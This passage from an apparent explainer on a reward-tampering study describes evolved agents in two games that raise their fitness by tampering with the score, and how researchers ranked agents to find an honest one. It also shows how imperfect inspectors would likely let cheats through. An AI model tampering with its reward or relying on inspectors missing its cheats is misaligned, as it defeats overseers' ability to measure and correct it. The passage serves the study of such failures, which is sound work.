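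The researchers consider the generic results promising, because a designer may not know enough about a future task to write a specific description. But the method worked in both games only with the task-specific descriptions, which gave the search much of the information behind the hidden safety score. The number of plants actually watered is close to the intended outcome, and standing on the tampering square doesn't change it. The final positions of the rocks and diamond similarly reveal most of what the original rules would have rewarded.

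### Finding the honest agent

Even if a population contains honest agents, someone has to identify them. The agents with the highest fitness are likely to be the ones that tampered with the score, since tampering raises it more than honest behaviour does.

The researchers demonstrated a simple way to find a safe agent. They ranked the agents produced by the quality diversity methods by fitness, then worked down from the top until they reached one that didn't cheat. In every population, this took a reasonable number of evaluations and found a safe agent that performed well. The procedure could save a great deal of work if a designer discovered a cheat only after a long and expensive run, because the designer would otherwise have to correct the score and start again.

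But in the demonstration, the researchers used the hidden safety score to identify the cheats. They accepted an agent if its safety score equalled its fitness in three evaluations. A designer with a real task has no such score, and a designer who had one could use it as the fitness function. The researchers left how to select safe agents in practice to later work.

A person or a program could inspect the agents instead, but even rare mistakes would matter, as they did for Vesper's inspector. Suppose 50 cheats rank above the best honest agent and the inspector misses one cheat in 20. It has a 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, chance of rejecting all 50, so the procedure would probably select a cheat. An inspector that missed one in 1,000 would reach the honest agent about 95 per cent of the time.
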